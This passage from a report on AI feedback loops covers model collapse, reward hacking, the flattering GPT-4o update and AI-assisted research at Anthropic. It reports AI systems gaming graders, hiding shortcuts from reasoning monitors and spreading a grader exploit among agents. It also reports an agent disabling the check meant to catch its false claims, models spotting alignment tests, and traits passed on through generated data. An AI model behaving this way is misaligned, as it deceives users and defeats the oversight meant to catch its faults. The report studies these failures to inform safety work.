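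How collapse is defined also matters for the most optimistic result. King's College London's *Scientists come up with way to overcome AI 'Data Cannibalism'* (May 2026) announced that a single data point from outside the loop might be enough to prevent collapse. Tom's Guide's *AI is destroying itself with 'data cannibalism'* notes that the researchers studied statistical models simpler than chatbots. A single point might prevent a complete loss of variety, but it can't replace thousands of lost rare cases.

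Schaeffer and colleagues consider the catastrophic versions of collapse easy to avoid, but they take the loss of rare cases seriously. An average score can hide this loss. If a model gets worse at a dialect that makes up 0.1% of its test and slightly better at everything else, its average score can still go up.

Developers can also buy from or copy one another, so one company's safeguards may not be enough. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) analyses networks of models that learn from each other's output. A model can train entirely on synthetic data without collapsing if the models supplying that data are stable, but instability in any model spreads to every model that learns from it, directly or indirectly.

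### Sorting and reweighting text

Developers could avoid much of the problem if they could recognise synthetic text. Taori and Hashimoto mention that researchers at Google began to watermark the output of a translation system because they were worried about training it on its own translations. Watermarks help only if other companies also use them and the marks survive editing.

Other methods change the training. *ForTIFAI* (2025) skips tokens that the model predicts with high confidence, on the theory that these are likely to be machine-written. In its experiments, models tolerated more than 2.3 times as much synthetic data before collapse began, so the method delays collapse but doesn't rule it out. *Learning by Surprise* (2024) favours text to which the model assigns low probability. It did at least as well as training on human data, without needing to identify which text was written by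 people and which by machines.

### How much of the web is machine-written

The best recent estimate of how much of the web is written with AI comes from the Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026). The researchers ran a detection program on 490,000 English-language pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. In a random sample of 10,000 pages from July 2026, 10% showed significant signs that AI had written or substantially edited them. Among pages published after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, the share was over a third.

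In early 2026, the program flagged about 9% of .com pages, 5% of .org pages and 1% of .edu and .gov pages. It had flagged about 1% of .com pages in 2021 and 2022, before ChatGPT existed. Most of those were probably false alarms, so such errors can explain only a small part of the later figures.

The figure for new pages is less certain because only 10% to 15% of pages carry a publication date, and Pew Research Center warns in its methodology that these are not a random subset of the web. Pew cites another 2026 study, based on the Internet Archive, that found a similar figure of 35% for new websites.

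Estimates of how much of the web is synthetic depend even more on the definition used. ITPro's *What is model collapse* reports that the marketing software company Ahrefs examined 900,000 pages in 2025 and classed 2.5% as purely AI-generated and another 71.7% as a mixture of human and AI writing. Counting the mixed pages raises the synthetic share from 2.5% to about three-quarters.

If about a third of new web text is generated, it is still on the safe side of the theory's 50% threshold. But that share is rising quickly, and it may differ from the share in training data because developers filter what they collect, keep older archives and add synthetic text of their own.

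### Have any real products got worse?

The experiments on collapse used small models that researchers trained themselves. They show what a loop can do, but not that one has damaged a product. Turgeman and Tirer point out that generative models have continued to improve dramatically while synthetic text has spread. Any harm from synthetic text has therefore been smaller than the gains from better methods, more computing power and more data.

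That does not rule out the quieter loss of rare cases. To detect it in a commercial model, researchers would need tests of rare knowledge that stay the same from version to version. To attribute the loss to synthetic data, they would also need an otherwise identical model trained without it, which would be very expensive at commercial scale.

### When people learn from the models

All of these remedies depend on human data that the models haven't affected. Wang and colleagues' proof, for instance, assumes that real data keep coming either from the same source or from one that moves closer to the truth. But some people change their minds after reading what models write, so models can affect human data too.

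Suppose that 60% of people favour one explanation of a historical event and 40% favour another, and that the evidence doesn't settle the matter. Chatbots always give the more popular explanation, and each year a random tenth of the population adopts whatever the chatbots say. The majority grows to 64% after one year, 68% after two and 86% after ten. By then, a developer who trained only on new human writing would still find that 86% supported the popular explanation. If the chatbots had presented the explanations in a 60/40 ratio, opinion would have stayed where it was.

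*Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) describes knowledge collapse as a continuous narrowing of ideas and argues that variety among models reduces it. In the example, a second chatbot that favoured the minority explanation would slow or stop the drift, but several chatbots that all favoured the majority explanation would not.

Written language has already changed. Bestvater and colleagues found that, on pages published since ChatGPT's release, em dashes became about twice as frequent between 2023 and 2026. Words typical of chatbots, such as "delve" and "testament", more than doubled in frequency. These counts combine human and machine writing, so they don't show whether people have begun to write like chatbots or have posted more chatbot text.

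The distinction between human and synthetic data may be getting harder to draw. Wang and colleagues note that people and AI systems now often draft and edit the same document over several rounds, which makes it neither purely human nor purely synthetic. A developer who wants 10% fresh human data must first decide whether to count such documents as human.

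## Models trained to satisfy an imperfect grader

Training on human writing teaches a language model which answers are plausible, but not which of them a user would want. To teach it that, developers then have a person, a program or another model grade its answers, and train it to produce high-scoring answers more often. All of these graders make mistakes, and the model can raise its score by producing answers that they score too highly.

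### Training from approval

The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback:

1. People compare pairs of answers to the same question and choose the better one.
2. The developer trains a reward model on these choices. It gives any answer a numerical score, meant to predict what people would prefer.
3. The language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and the developer adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely.
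4. The developer deploys the result, people rate its answers, and their ratings go into the next round.

The standard formula in step 2 says that if answer A scores a points and answer B scores b, the chance that a person prefers A is

1 ÷ (1 + e^(−(a − b))).

If 75% of people prefer answer A to answer B, A's score is about 1.1 points higher. The reward model can then score millions of answers that nobody has read.

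Step 3 usually includes a penalty for moving away from the language model's original behaviour. With a penalty of strength β, the best compromise multiplies the odds of giving A instead of B by e^((a − b)/β). Suppose A is a flattering answer, B is a frank one, and the model initially gives each half the time. At β = 1, the odds of flattery become 3 to 1, so the model flatters 75% of the time, which matches the share of people who prefer flattery. At β = 0.25, the odds become 81 to 1, so the model flatters almost 99% of the time, even though 25% of people prefer the frank answer.

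Repeated training can have the same effect gradually. If each round starts from the previous model and people's preferences stay the same, four rounds at β = 1 multiply the odds against the frank answer by 3 × 3 × 3 × 3, again 81. By then, people see the frank answer about once in 82 attempts, so new ratings contain little evidence about it.

Developers can limit this by starting each round from the same base model. According to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI does start from a base model, but first trains it on ideal responses that people or existing models wrote. Later models could pick up some habits of earlier ones that way.

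### Goodhart's law

A reward model estimates approval, and approval is a proxy for quality. Under Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target.

An invented example shows how this happens. Suppose a model writes three kinds of answer:

- 50% are good, with a true quality of 8 out of 10.
- 49% are mediocre, with a true quality of 4.
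- 1% are confident, flattering and wrong, with a true quality of 1.

The grader scores the first two kinds correctly but gives the third kind a 10. The developer has the model write several answers and keeps the one with the highest score.

| Answers to choose from | Chosen answer is wrong but flattering | Average score | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 6.1 | 6.0 |
| 4 | 4% | 7.8 | 7.5 |
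| 16 | 15% | 8.3 | 7.0 |
| 64 | 47% | 8.9 | 4.7 |
| 256 | 92% | 9.8 | 1.5 |

Choosing the highest-scoring of a few answers improves quality, because it removes mediocre ones. With more answers to choose from, the score continues to rise while quality falls to a quarter of its starting level. In a test on ordinary answers, this grader would be right 99% of the time, but with 256 answers to choose from, it picks a bad one 92% of the time, because selection favours the answers it gets wrong.

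Imperfect graders do this much damage when they make rare, large errors. If their errors and true quality instead follow bell curves and are unrelated, selecting harder for high scores keeps raising true quality, though by less than the scores rise.

Developers can penalise such errors as they find them. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) tests a method that looks for suspicious patterns during training and adds penalties for them. Reward hacking means getting a high score without doing what the designers intended. In a clinical counselling task, some patterns became much rarer once the method penalised them, but the most common ones persisted at low rates until the end of training. One pattern kept spreading until a penalty covered it explicitly.

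In the invented example, a penalty that fixed the flattering answers would bring quality close to 8. If another flaw affected one answer in 10,000, it would decide only about 2.5% of choices among 256 answers, but about 63% of choices among 10,000. A grader good enough for today's training may therefore fail when the developer trains harder.

### The flattering version of GPT-4o

In April 2025 OpenAI released and then withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. Because the company published accounts of the incident, it is one of the best-documented cases of a deployed model that learned to please its users too much.

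OpenAI had tested several changes separately, including new ways to use feedback, memory of past conversations and fresher data, and each had looked beneficial. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

A small change in weights can have a large effect. Suppose the main signal scores a frank answer 8 and a flattering one 6, while user ratings score them 5 and 8. With 30% of the weight on user ratings, the frank answer wins by 7.1 to 6.6. With 50%, the flattering answer wins by 7 to 6.5. The preferred answer changes at 40%, even though the scores from each signal stay the same. OpenAI did not publish its actual weights.

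The release began on 24 April and finished the next day. As well as flattering people, the new version validated their doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. OpenAI acknowledged that this raised concerns about mental health and emotional over-reliance. Its first account of the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

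The update had passed OpenAI's review. Automated tests of skills and behaviour looked good, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a release mostly concerned direct harm by malicious users. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, and others worried about its tone and style, but none flagged sycophancy. A small number of users tried the new version and seemed to like it. OpenAI chose the results of this trial over the testers' doubts, and later called this the wrong decision.

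The trial was weak evidence because it measured the same kind of thing as the new reward. In its user trials, OpenAI looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. If users reward flattery, a model trained on their ratings should do well on all three. Twitter's engagement ranking had a similar advantage in tests that measured time on the site.

By Sunday OpenAI could see the problem. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before a conversation. On Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. It then promised to add tests for sycophancy, try some models with volunteers before release, and block releases over behaviour problems even when user trials looked good.

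The evidence about the cause is less complete. OpenAI described its explanation as an early assessment and did not publish a comparison between the update and a version without the thumbs-up reward. It said memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but that it had no evidence of a broad effect. Users' ratings affected a model, but neither account mentions whether their ratings of the sycophantic version were used to train a later one, so the episode documents only one pass through the loop.

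### When a model grades a model

Human ratings are slow and expensive, so developers often use a language model as the grader. This can work well when the task is clear. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) gave AI systems programming problems that were easy to cheat on. They compared a language model's verdicts with those of human reviewers and found that the model was highly effective at detecting unambiguous cheating. Extra tests that the programs had not seen added little.

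Matters of taste are harder to grade. If a developer trains a model on scores that favour its own writing, as happened in résumé screening, its existing style becomes more common. The grader's preference then works like the flattery in the earlier example, but without a user involved.

*Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) measured how self-grading affected stories by Qwen3-4B, a small language model. One version was trained with RaR, which used the model's own checks as a reward. Another was trained with RcRL, which trains in stages and scores answers by comparing them in pairs.

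| Version | Repetition score (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Before this training | 11.51 |
| After RaR | 13.58 |
| After RcRL | 7.52 |

The RaR version also inserted non-English tokens into its stories. One sample has a string of stray symbols in its opening sentence, which a human editor would have removed. The RcRL result shows that self-grading doesn't always make writing more repetitive, though a story with a low repetition score can still be bad.

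Adding a second model as a grader helps only to the extent that it makes different mistakes from the first. Suppose two graders each miss 20% of faulty answers. If their misses are independent, only 4% of faulty answers get past both. If half of each grader's misses come from a shared blind spot, about 11% get past both, 10% because of the blind spot and about 1% by coincidence. A third grader with the same blind spot would lower the total only to about 10%, compared with 0.8% for three independent graders.

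The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has warned that models from the same family may share blind spots. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) reports a simulated security test in which OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra monitored GPT-6 Astra. When the monitor saw only a record of GPT-6 Astra's actions, it missed 19% of the cases where GPT-6 Astra had broken the rules. When it could also read GPT-6 Astra's full written reasoning, it missed 51%.

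One possible explanation is that the monitor accepted plausible justifications in the reasoning. But OpenAI's documentation does not explain the drop or give the number of cases. The comparison also included no monitor from another company, so it can't show how many of the misses came from a shared blind spot. OpenAI had temporarily asked the institute to process full reasoning only with OpenAI's models. The institute says this made its evaluations less effective and harder to compare.

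### Answers that something else can check

Self-training works best when there is an external check on whether an answer is right. DeepMind's AlphaZero could become stronger than any human chess player by playing against itself because the rules of chess determine who won. Programs can often check mathematical answers and computer code too. The model generates many answers, and the developer trains it on the ones that pass the check.

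Training a model on the best of its own answers can improve it. If a model solves a problem in 30% of attempts, eight attempts will include at least one correct answer about 94% of the time. A perfect checker would pick out the correct ones, so the model would learn from answers better than its average.

An imperfect checker becomes less useful as problems get harder. Suppose it accepts every correct answer and also 1% of wrong ones:

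| Correct attempts | Accepted answers that are correct |
|---|---|
| 30% | 98% |
| 1% | 50% |
| 0.1% | 9% |
| None, because the task is impossible | 0% |

The checker is equally accurate in every row. Its mistakes hardly matter on easy problems, but on very hard ones the model learns mostly from wrong answers that the checker accepted. On an impossible task, a model can earn a reward only by exploiting a mistake by the checker.

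In an August 2026 study described in Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization*, Anthropic researchers tested what such tasks teach by training a version of Claude on the worst training tasks they could find. This version, which they nicknamed Hacker Opus, often cheated on graded tasks but otherwise behaved no worse than the ordinary version. It refused to help with a terrorist plot, for example, but the researchers could get it to do such things by telling it that it would be graded and making a grader clearly visible.

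That result is partly reassuring, because the bad behaviour stayed mostly within graded tasks. But Nishimura-Gasparian (2026) cites work in which rewards that models could game led to wider problems after deployment, including sabotage of code and oversight. The two findings may differ because the models and training tasks differ, so a developer can't assume that cheating will stay within graded tasks.

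AI agents can exploit a flawed grader even in mathematics. In *DeepMind's agents cheated. Then other agents told on them*, Constantin (2026) describes an experiment in which DeepMind gave 71 mathematical conjectures to 100 Gemini agents, models that carry out tasks on their own, and told them not to cheat. One agent found a flaw in the grader, and the exploit spread through the group in 27 minutes. Of the 100 agents, 14% cheated and about a quarter reported the problem. As in the hiring game in Toma City, the behaviour developed without any retraining.

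### Penalising what a model writes about its reasoning

Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer or act. Developers check this text for cheating, often by having another model read it. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) reported that models often stated in their reasoning that they intended to cheat, and that a monitor could catch them by reading it.

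OpenAI penalised a model whenever its reasoning mentioned cheating. Most of the cheating continued, but the reasoning no longer revealed it. OpenAI advised developers against applying strong training pressure to written reasoning.

Google has since reported doing this by accident. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was mistakenly applied to a model's written reasoning. The model openly discussed 61% fewer shortcuts, but the share of its shortcuts that it didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Counting only the shortcuts it discussed would have overstated the improvement.

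Suppose a model takes a shortcut in 20 of 100 tasks and mentions it in 18 of them. A reviewer sees 82 clean records, but in 2 of them, about 2.4%, the model took a shortcut without mentioning it. Now suppose that training with a penalty for visible shortcuts teaches the model to mention only 12 of the 20. Visible shortcuts fall by a third, but the model takes as many as before. The reviewer now sees 88 clean records, of which 8, or about 9%, are misleading, almost four times the earlier rate.

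Penalising the shortcut itself encourages the model to do the task properly. If the penalty is for describing the shortcut in its reasoning, the model can avoid it by not taking the shortcut or by not describing it, and the second is often easier. Before this penalty, leaving out the description did not increase the model's reward, so its reasoning was useful evidence of the shortcut.

According to Google's safety report, as quoted in the Substack review *Gemini 4 Argon*, the company's policy is to avoid training directly against its monitors or using their output as a reward. The review also says that Argon can often evade a monitor of its reasoning when it has an incentive to, though it then performs worse on hard tasks. Avoiding this kind of training therefore doesn't guarantee that the reasoning is complete.

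A policy can also fail because of a software error. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* criticises Anthropic over a technical error that exposed about 8% of written reasoning to the reward function. ("CoT" stands for chain of thought, another name for written reasoning.) The error affected the models Claude Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and went unnoticed for a long time. When reasoning is exposed, the reward can shape it, but how much it does so depends on what the grader rewards.

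### How often current models cheat

Gray Swan, an AI security startup, published comparable cheating rates in its Frontier Hazard Tracker in December 2026. The test puts AI agents in 25 scenarios where they could get a good result without doing the task as instructed. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports the lowest rates, and Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives the highest:

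| Model | Cheating rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Grok 4.7 (SpaceXAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

Such a wide range suggests that models can become more capable without cheating frequently. The tracker doesn't show which differences in training are responsible, though Gray Swan says models often learn to cheat from being rewarded for passing a check.

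Gray Swan argues that the cheating rate should be "very close to 0%" because agents meet opportunities to cheat many times a day. If each opportunity were independent, an agent that cheats 0.8% of the time would have a 55% chance of cheating at least once in 100 opportunities. An agent that cheats 4.1% of the time would have a 98% chance.

However, real opportunities to cheat may be rarer or less tempting than those in the test. An average over 25 scenarios also doesn't show how the cheating is distributed. A model that always cheated in one scenario and never in the others would score 4%, the same as a model that cheated 4% of the time in every scenario, but the first would be much easier to fix.

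Rates from different tests aren't comparable either. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* covers AISI's cybersecurity tests of five models from OpenAI and Anthropic, where GPT-5.4 had a cheating rate of 14.1%. Those tests used different tasks and rules from Gray Swan's, so the gap between 14.1% and Astra's 0.8% doesn't measure OpenAI's progress.

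AISI points out that cheating can also make a model look more capable than it is, because it may pass a difficult test without having the skill the test measures. If the developer uses the test score to choose which version to release or train further, the cheating version has an advantage.

Goodhart's law applies to the tracker too. Developers now have a reason to train their models to score low on it, and a model could learn to behave well in scenarios like Gray Swan's while still cheating elsewhere. Testing models on scenarios that developers have not seen would help distinguish this from real improvement.

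## AI systems that help build their successors

Besides using models for grading, AI companies now have them write code, generate training data and run experiments for the models that will replace them. Researchers call it recursive self-improvement when a system can design and develop its own successor with no human help. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, said in June 2026 that it had not reached that point.

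### What Claude does at Anthropic

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how the company divides the work:

| Step | What Claude does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Writing code | Wrote over 80% of the code added to the company's codebase, as of May 2026 | Direct and review the work |
| Reviewing code | Checks proposed changes for bugs and security flaws | Review changes too, but more slowly than Claude writes them |
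| Running experiments | Writes, runs and times variations to reach a set goal | Choose the goal and how to measure success |
| Choosing research | Suggests next steps | Decide which problems matter and which results to trust |

Before February 2025, Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of Anthropic's code. AI's share of the code has also grown at other companies, and Alphabet reported in 2026 that AI generated half of Google's new code. Models also write some of the training data for their successors, including at OpenAI. People still approve releases, but they can make mistakes, as OpenAI did with the flattering version of GPT-4o.

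The data and grades that an AI system generates affect what its successor learns from. Its code and experiments change how a company trains the successor, even if the data stay the same.

It is hard to tell how much this help increases productivity. Anthropic's typical engineer added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but the company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), of the evaluation group METR, calculated that the increase in code implies more than double the output per researcher, if the new code is as good as the old. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree. In a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff at Anthropic, the median estimate was that they could produce four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as without AI. Anthropic thinks the real figure was somewhat lower.

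Some of the company's evidence also comes from its own models. Claude's success rate on the most open-ended coding tasks rose from 26% to 76% in six months, but another Claude model classified which sessions had succeeded. If that model is biased towards Claude's way of working, much as language models were biased towards their own résumé summaries, the 76% figure is too high, although a constant bias wouldn't explain the rise.

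Tests with a fixed measure of success are easier to interpret. Anthropic gives each new model some code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run faster. Claude Opus 4 averaged a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to achieve a fourfold speed-up.

In a more ambitious test, Claude agents studied whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. A score of 0% meant that the stronger model did no better than its supervisor, and 100% meant that it did as well as if it had learned from correct answers. Two human researchers reached 23% in about a week. The agents reached 97% after 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of computing, and they designed every experiment themselves. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result didn't transfer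 cleanly to full-sized models.

### How a successor inherits a flaw

A successor can pick up a flaw from the text or grades that an earlier model produced. A bug in training code can also affect several models in a row, as happened when an error exposed models' written reasoning to Anthropic's reward function.

Developers can at least search generated text for bias and remove it. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Subliminal Learning*, found that a trait can get through even when the text appears to have nothing to do with it. Their main experiment worked like this:

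1. They told GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, that it loved owls. This was the "teacher".
2. They asked the teacher to continue lists of numbers.
3. They threw out any answer that wasn't a plain list of numbers and kept 10,000 of the rest.
4. They trained a fresh copy of GPT-4.1 nano, the "student", on those lists.
5. They asked the student to name its favourite animal.

The student chose owls more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% before training. Students trained on an ordinary teacher's numbers showed no such increase.

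The researchers repeated the owl test with a version of GPT-4.1 that had become broadly malicious after training on insecure code. They also removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666. The student gave malicious answers to nearly 10% of ordinary questions. The original model never did, and students of ordinary teachers did so less than 1% of the time. Students also became malicious when trained on the malicious teacher's written reasoning about maths problems, even after the researchers had filtered out wrong and suspicious answers.

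The effect mostly disappeared unless the teacher and student had the same base model, or base models that started from the same settings. There is a short mathematical explanation for this.

Suppose both models start with identical settings, and training then changes the teacher's settings by a small amount Δ. On any input, the two models' outputs now differ by about JΔ, where J records how strongly each setting affects the output. If the student takes one small training step to reduce the squared difference, its settings move by a positive multiple of JᵀJΔ. To see whether this is in the teacher's direction, multiply it by Δ:

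Δ · JᵀJΔ = |JΔ|².

Because a squared length can't be negative, imitating the teacher on any input, even a list of numbers, can move the student towards the teacher's settings but not away from them. If the student starts from different settings than the teacher did, the same output no longer corresponds to the same change in settings, and the guarantee fails.

The proof covers a single small training step, but real training takes many, so Cloud and colleagues also tested a small image classifier. They trained a teacher to recognise handwritten digits, then trained a student only to match three meaningless extra outputs of the teacher on images of random noise. The student then recognised over half of real digits, compared with the 10% expected from guessing.

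Later work suggests that the effect is real but easy to disrupt. *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* (Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues, 2025) traced it to a few tokens where teachers with different preferences would write different things. Leaving those tokens out of training removed most of the effect, and paraphrasing the prompts was usually enough to suppress it.

A company that builds a model's successor on a new base model should therefore be fairly safe from this kind of inheritance, but not from bias visible in the text. The risk is greater when a company uses one version of a model to generate training data for another version with the same base.

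These experiments cover one generation, so they don't show whether an inherited flaw would grow. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of its answers. If each successor misbehaves 1.5 times as often as its predecessor, the rate reaches about 26% after eight generations. If each misbehaves 0.8 times as often, the rate falls below 0.2%. Anthropic warns that rare misalignment "could compound as the models build their successors".

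### An agent that rewrites its own code

Researchers have also let an AI agent modify itself directly. In *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025), Zhang, Hu and colleagues started with a simple coding agent, made up of a language model and a program that gave the model tools and instructions. The name refers to an older theoretical machine that rewrites itself only after proving that the change will help. Such proofs are impractical, so the researchers tested each change instead.

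In each round, the system picked an agent from an archive, favouring those with high scores and few descendants. That agent examined records of its failures, proposed an improvement and edited its own program. The system then tested the new version on programming problems and added it to the archive if it could still edit code. Keeping weaker versions helped because some of them later led to better ones.

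After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the problems from SWE-bench, a test based on real software bugs, up from 20%. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. Among other changes, the agents had given themselves better tools for editing files and learned to compare several attempted solutions. These changes also helped when the researchers swapped in a different language model.

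The agent improved its tools and working methods, but its underlying language model never changed. The agent also couldn't change the rules for choosing which versions to keep.

Even so, the system cheated when the researchers asked it to stop agents from falsely claiming to have run tests. One version got a perfect score by disabling the method the researchers used to detect these claims. They caught it because the archive kept the code of every version. Other models have the same problem when they exploit their graders, but here the agent could edit part of the grader.

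### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The best outside evidence on how much AI speeds up a company's research is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a nonprofit, examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 of its employees between 12 August and 29 October. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

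Much of the public evidence comes from an index that combines scores on many tests. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) shows how much the result depends on the method:

| Estimate | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2; between 1.3 and 3 would not surprise it |
| Anthropic's index since October 2025 | 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
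| The same index under other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4 |

METR was confident that the acceleration did not come from faster growth in the computing power used for training. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. On that estimate, if Anthropic's pace doubled, it would have risen to about 1.2 times its original level without AI's help.

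In informal polls, employees gave a much higher figure, estimating that the newest internal model made them up to 12 times as fast. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR treated this as very weak evidence, because people had answered with little thought and one person's faster work doesn't speed up a whole company by the same amount. METR also warned that the acceleration may look larger than it was, because the index favours tasks with answers that are easy to check and Anthropic's earlier progress may have been unusually slow.

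Outsiders can't check the rest of the case. METR's full report ran to about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic told METR that this was confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". In a statement that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would give competitors a roadmap and increase the risks that worried METR. He acknowledged that the details were also commercially sensitive.

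That is a reasonable argument against publication, but a weaker one against showing the evidence to a regulator or a parliament in confidence. On 4 December, White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, told a House of Commons committee that the company broadly agreed with METR's conclusions but would not hand over the full report. Byrne (2026), who chairs the committee, asked the same day for a confidential copy by 11 December.

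### Meeting the threshold

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at the point where AI-assisted research doubles the pace of progress. The company's public risk report in August said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less certain, with a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report.

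METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought the company might already have crossed its early-warning threshold by then.

On 10 November, in a filing for its planned stock market listing, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, rather than on observations of current ones. A day earlier, it had stated in its documentation for Claude Mythos 5.2 that this model did not meet the threshold, although the assessment was uncertain. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that both statements can be true, since one is about a single model and the other about the direction of the company's research.

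### Faster progress and runaway progress

A company that works twice as fast isn't necessarily in a runaway loop. Suppose it used to take 12 months to develop each new generation of models. The future depends on what AI does to the later gaps:

| Effect of AI | Months per generation | Long run |
|---|---|---|
| Doubles the pace once | 12, 6, 6, 6 … | A steady six months |
| Cuts every gap by 20% | 12, 9.6, 7.7, 6.1 … | Gaps shrink towards zero |
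| Cuts only the part of the gap above three months by 20% | 12, 10.2, 8.8, 7.6 … | Settles at three months |

Only the second row is a runaway loop. Taken literally, it implies an unlimited number of generations within five years, which is impossible because training and testing take time. The third row accounts for that time, and the pace levels off. A measured pace of about twice the old one could come from any of the three.

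Control depends on whether people can understand what the systems are doing, change their direction and stop them, rather than on how fast development moves. Even a slow process can be out of control if nobody checks it. METR found that AI mainly assisted Anthropic's researchers and had so far made few fully autonomous contributions, although METR saw signs that these would soon matter more.

Competition makes stopping harder. Anthropic says it would expect to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. It could pause alone, but argues that this would mostly put another company in the lead.

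### What still holds the loop back

Speeding up one part of a job leaves the other parts to limit the total, a rule that computer scientists call Amdahl's law. If a share p of the work becomes k times as fast, the whole job becomes

1 ÷ (1 − p + p/k)

times as fast. If coding takes half of a project's time and AI makes it ten times as fast, the project goes only 1.8 times as fast. Even instant coding could only double the pace.

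Experiments also need computing power, and faster programming doesn't provide more of it. Before METR's assessment, *My picture of the present in AI* estimated that making engineering 1.6 times as fast sped up overall progress by only 15% to 20%. METR's later figure is much higher, but the company's progress still only doubled, while employees thought they were up to 12 times as fast.

Judgement is another constraint. Anthropic took 129 moments when a researcher had taken an unhelpful direction and had its models suggest alternatives. Another Claude model rated Mythos Preview's suggestion better than the researcher's choice 64% of the time, up from 51% for the best model five months earlier. But on 127 occasions when the researcher had made a strong choice, the models' suggestions were rated better only about 20% of the time.

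These limits may not last. METR saw no evidence that a shortage of ideas, data or computing power would prevent further progress in the next 12 months. It wasn't confident in this conclusion, and its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment.

### Keeping up with the output

Human review also slows the loop, and Anthropic reports that it has already become a bottleneck. Engineers who could read only as much code as in 2024 would now review one line in eight. The company can either slow down or let models do more of the reviewing.

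Anthropic has added an automated Claude code reviewer. Tests on past changes found that the reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on Anthropic's website. This is a real improvement, because existing checks had missed all of those bugs. But the reviewer would still have missed the rest, and it may share blind spots with the Claude model that wrote the code.

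Testing finished models is getting harder as well. In a November 2026 study listed in METR's *Notes*, Girit, Hariharan and Shor examined 19 tests of alignment, meaning whether a model behaves as its developers intend, and 36 tests of capability. Recent models were increasingly able to tell alignment tests from capability tests, often because the setting looked fake or the task looked like a trap. A model that recognises an alignment test could behave well during it and differently elsewhere, although recognising the test doesn't prove that it would.

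In a letter in late November, the UK's AI Security Institute told Prime Minister Andy Burnham that AI capabilities could outpace people's ability to oversee and control them. LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause 'significant harm' without new rules* quotes the institute as saying it was "highly uncertain" about this. According to UA.News' *British PM to create AI committee*, the institute also said that there was no reliable evidence that current safety methods would work on much more powerful systems, and that signs of recursive self-improvement might appear only after it had begun.

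## Why a closed loop is hard to audit

A single bias test can reveal a gap between groups, but not its cause or whether it is growing. A feedback loop makes both harder to determine. The system's past decisions determined which outcomes were recorded and changed some of those outcomes. Its owner may have replaced the version that made those decisions, and nobody observed what would have happened without the system.

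### Missing repayments

Suppose 1,000 people apply for a loan. The lender approves 100 of them, and 95 repay. An auditor wants to know how many of the 1,000 would have repaid.

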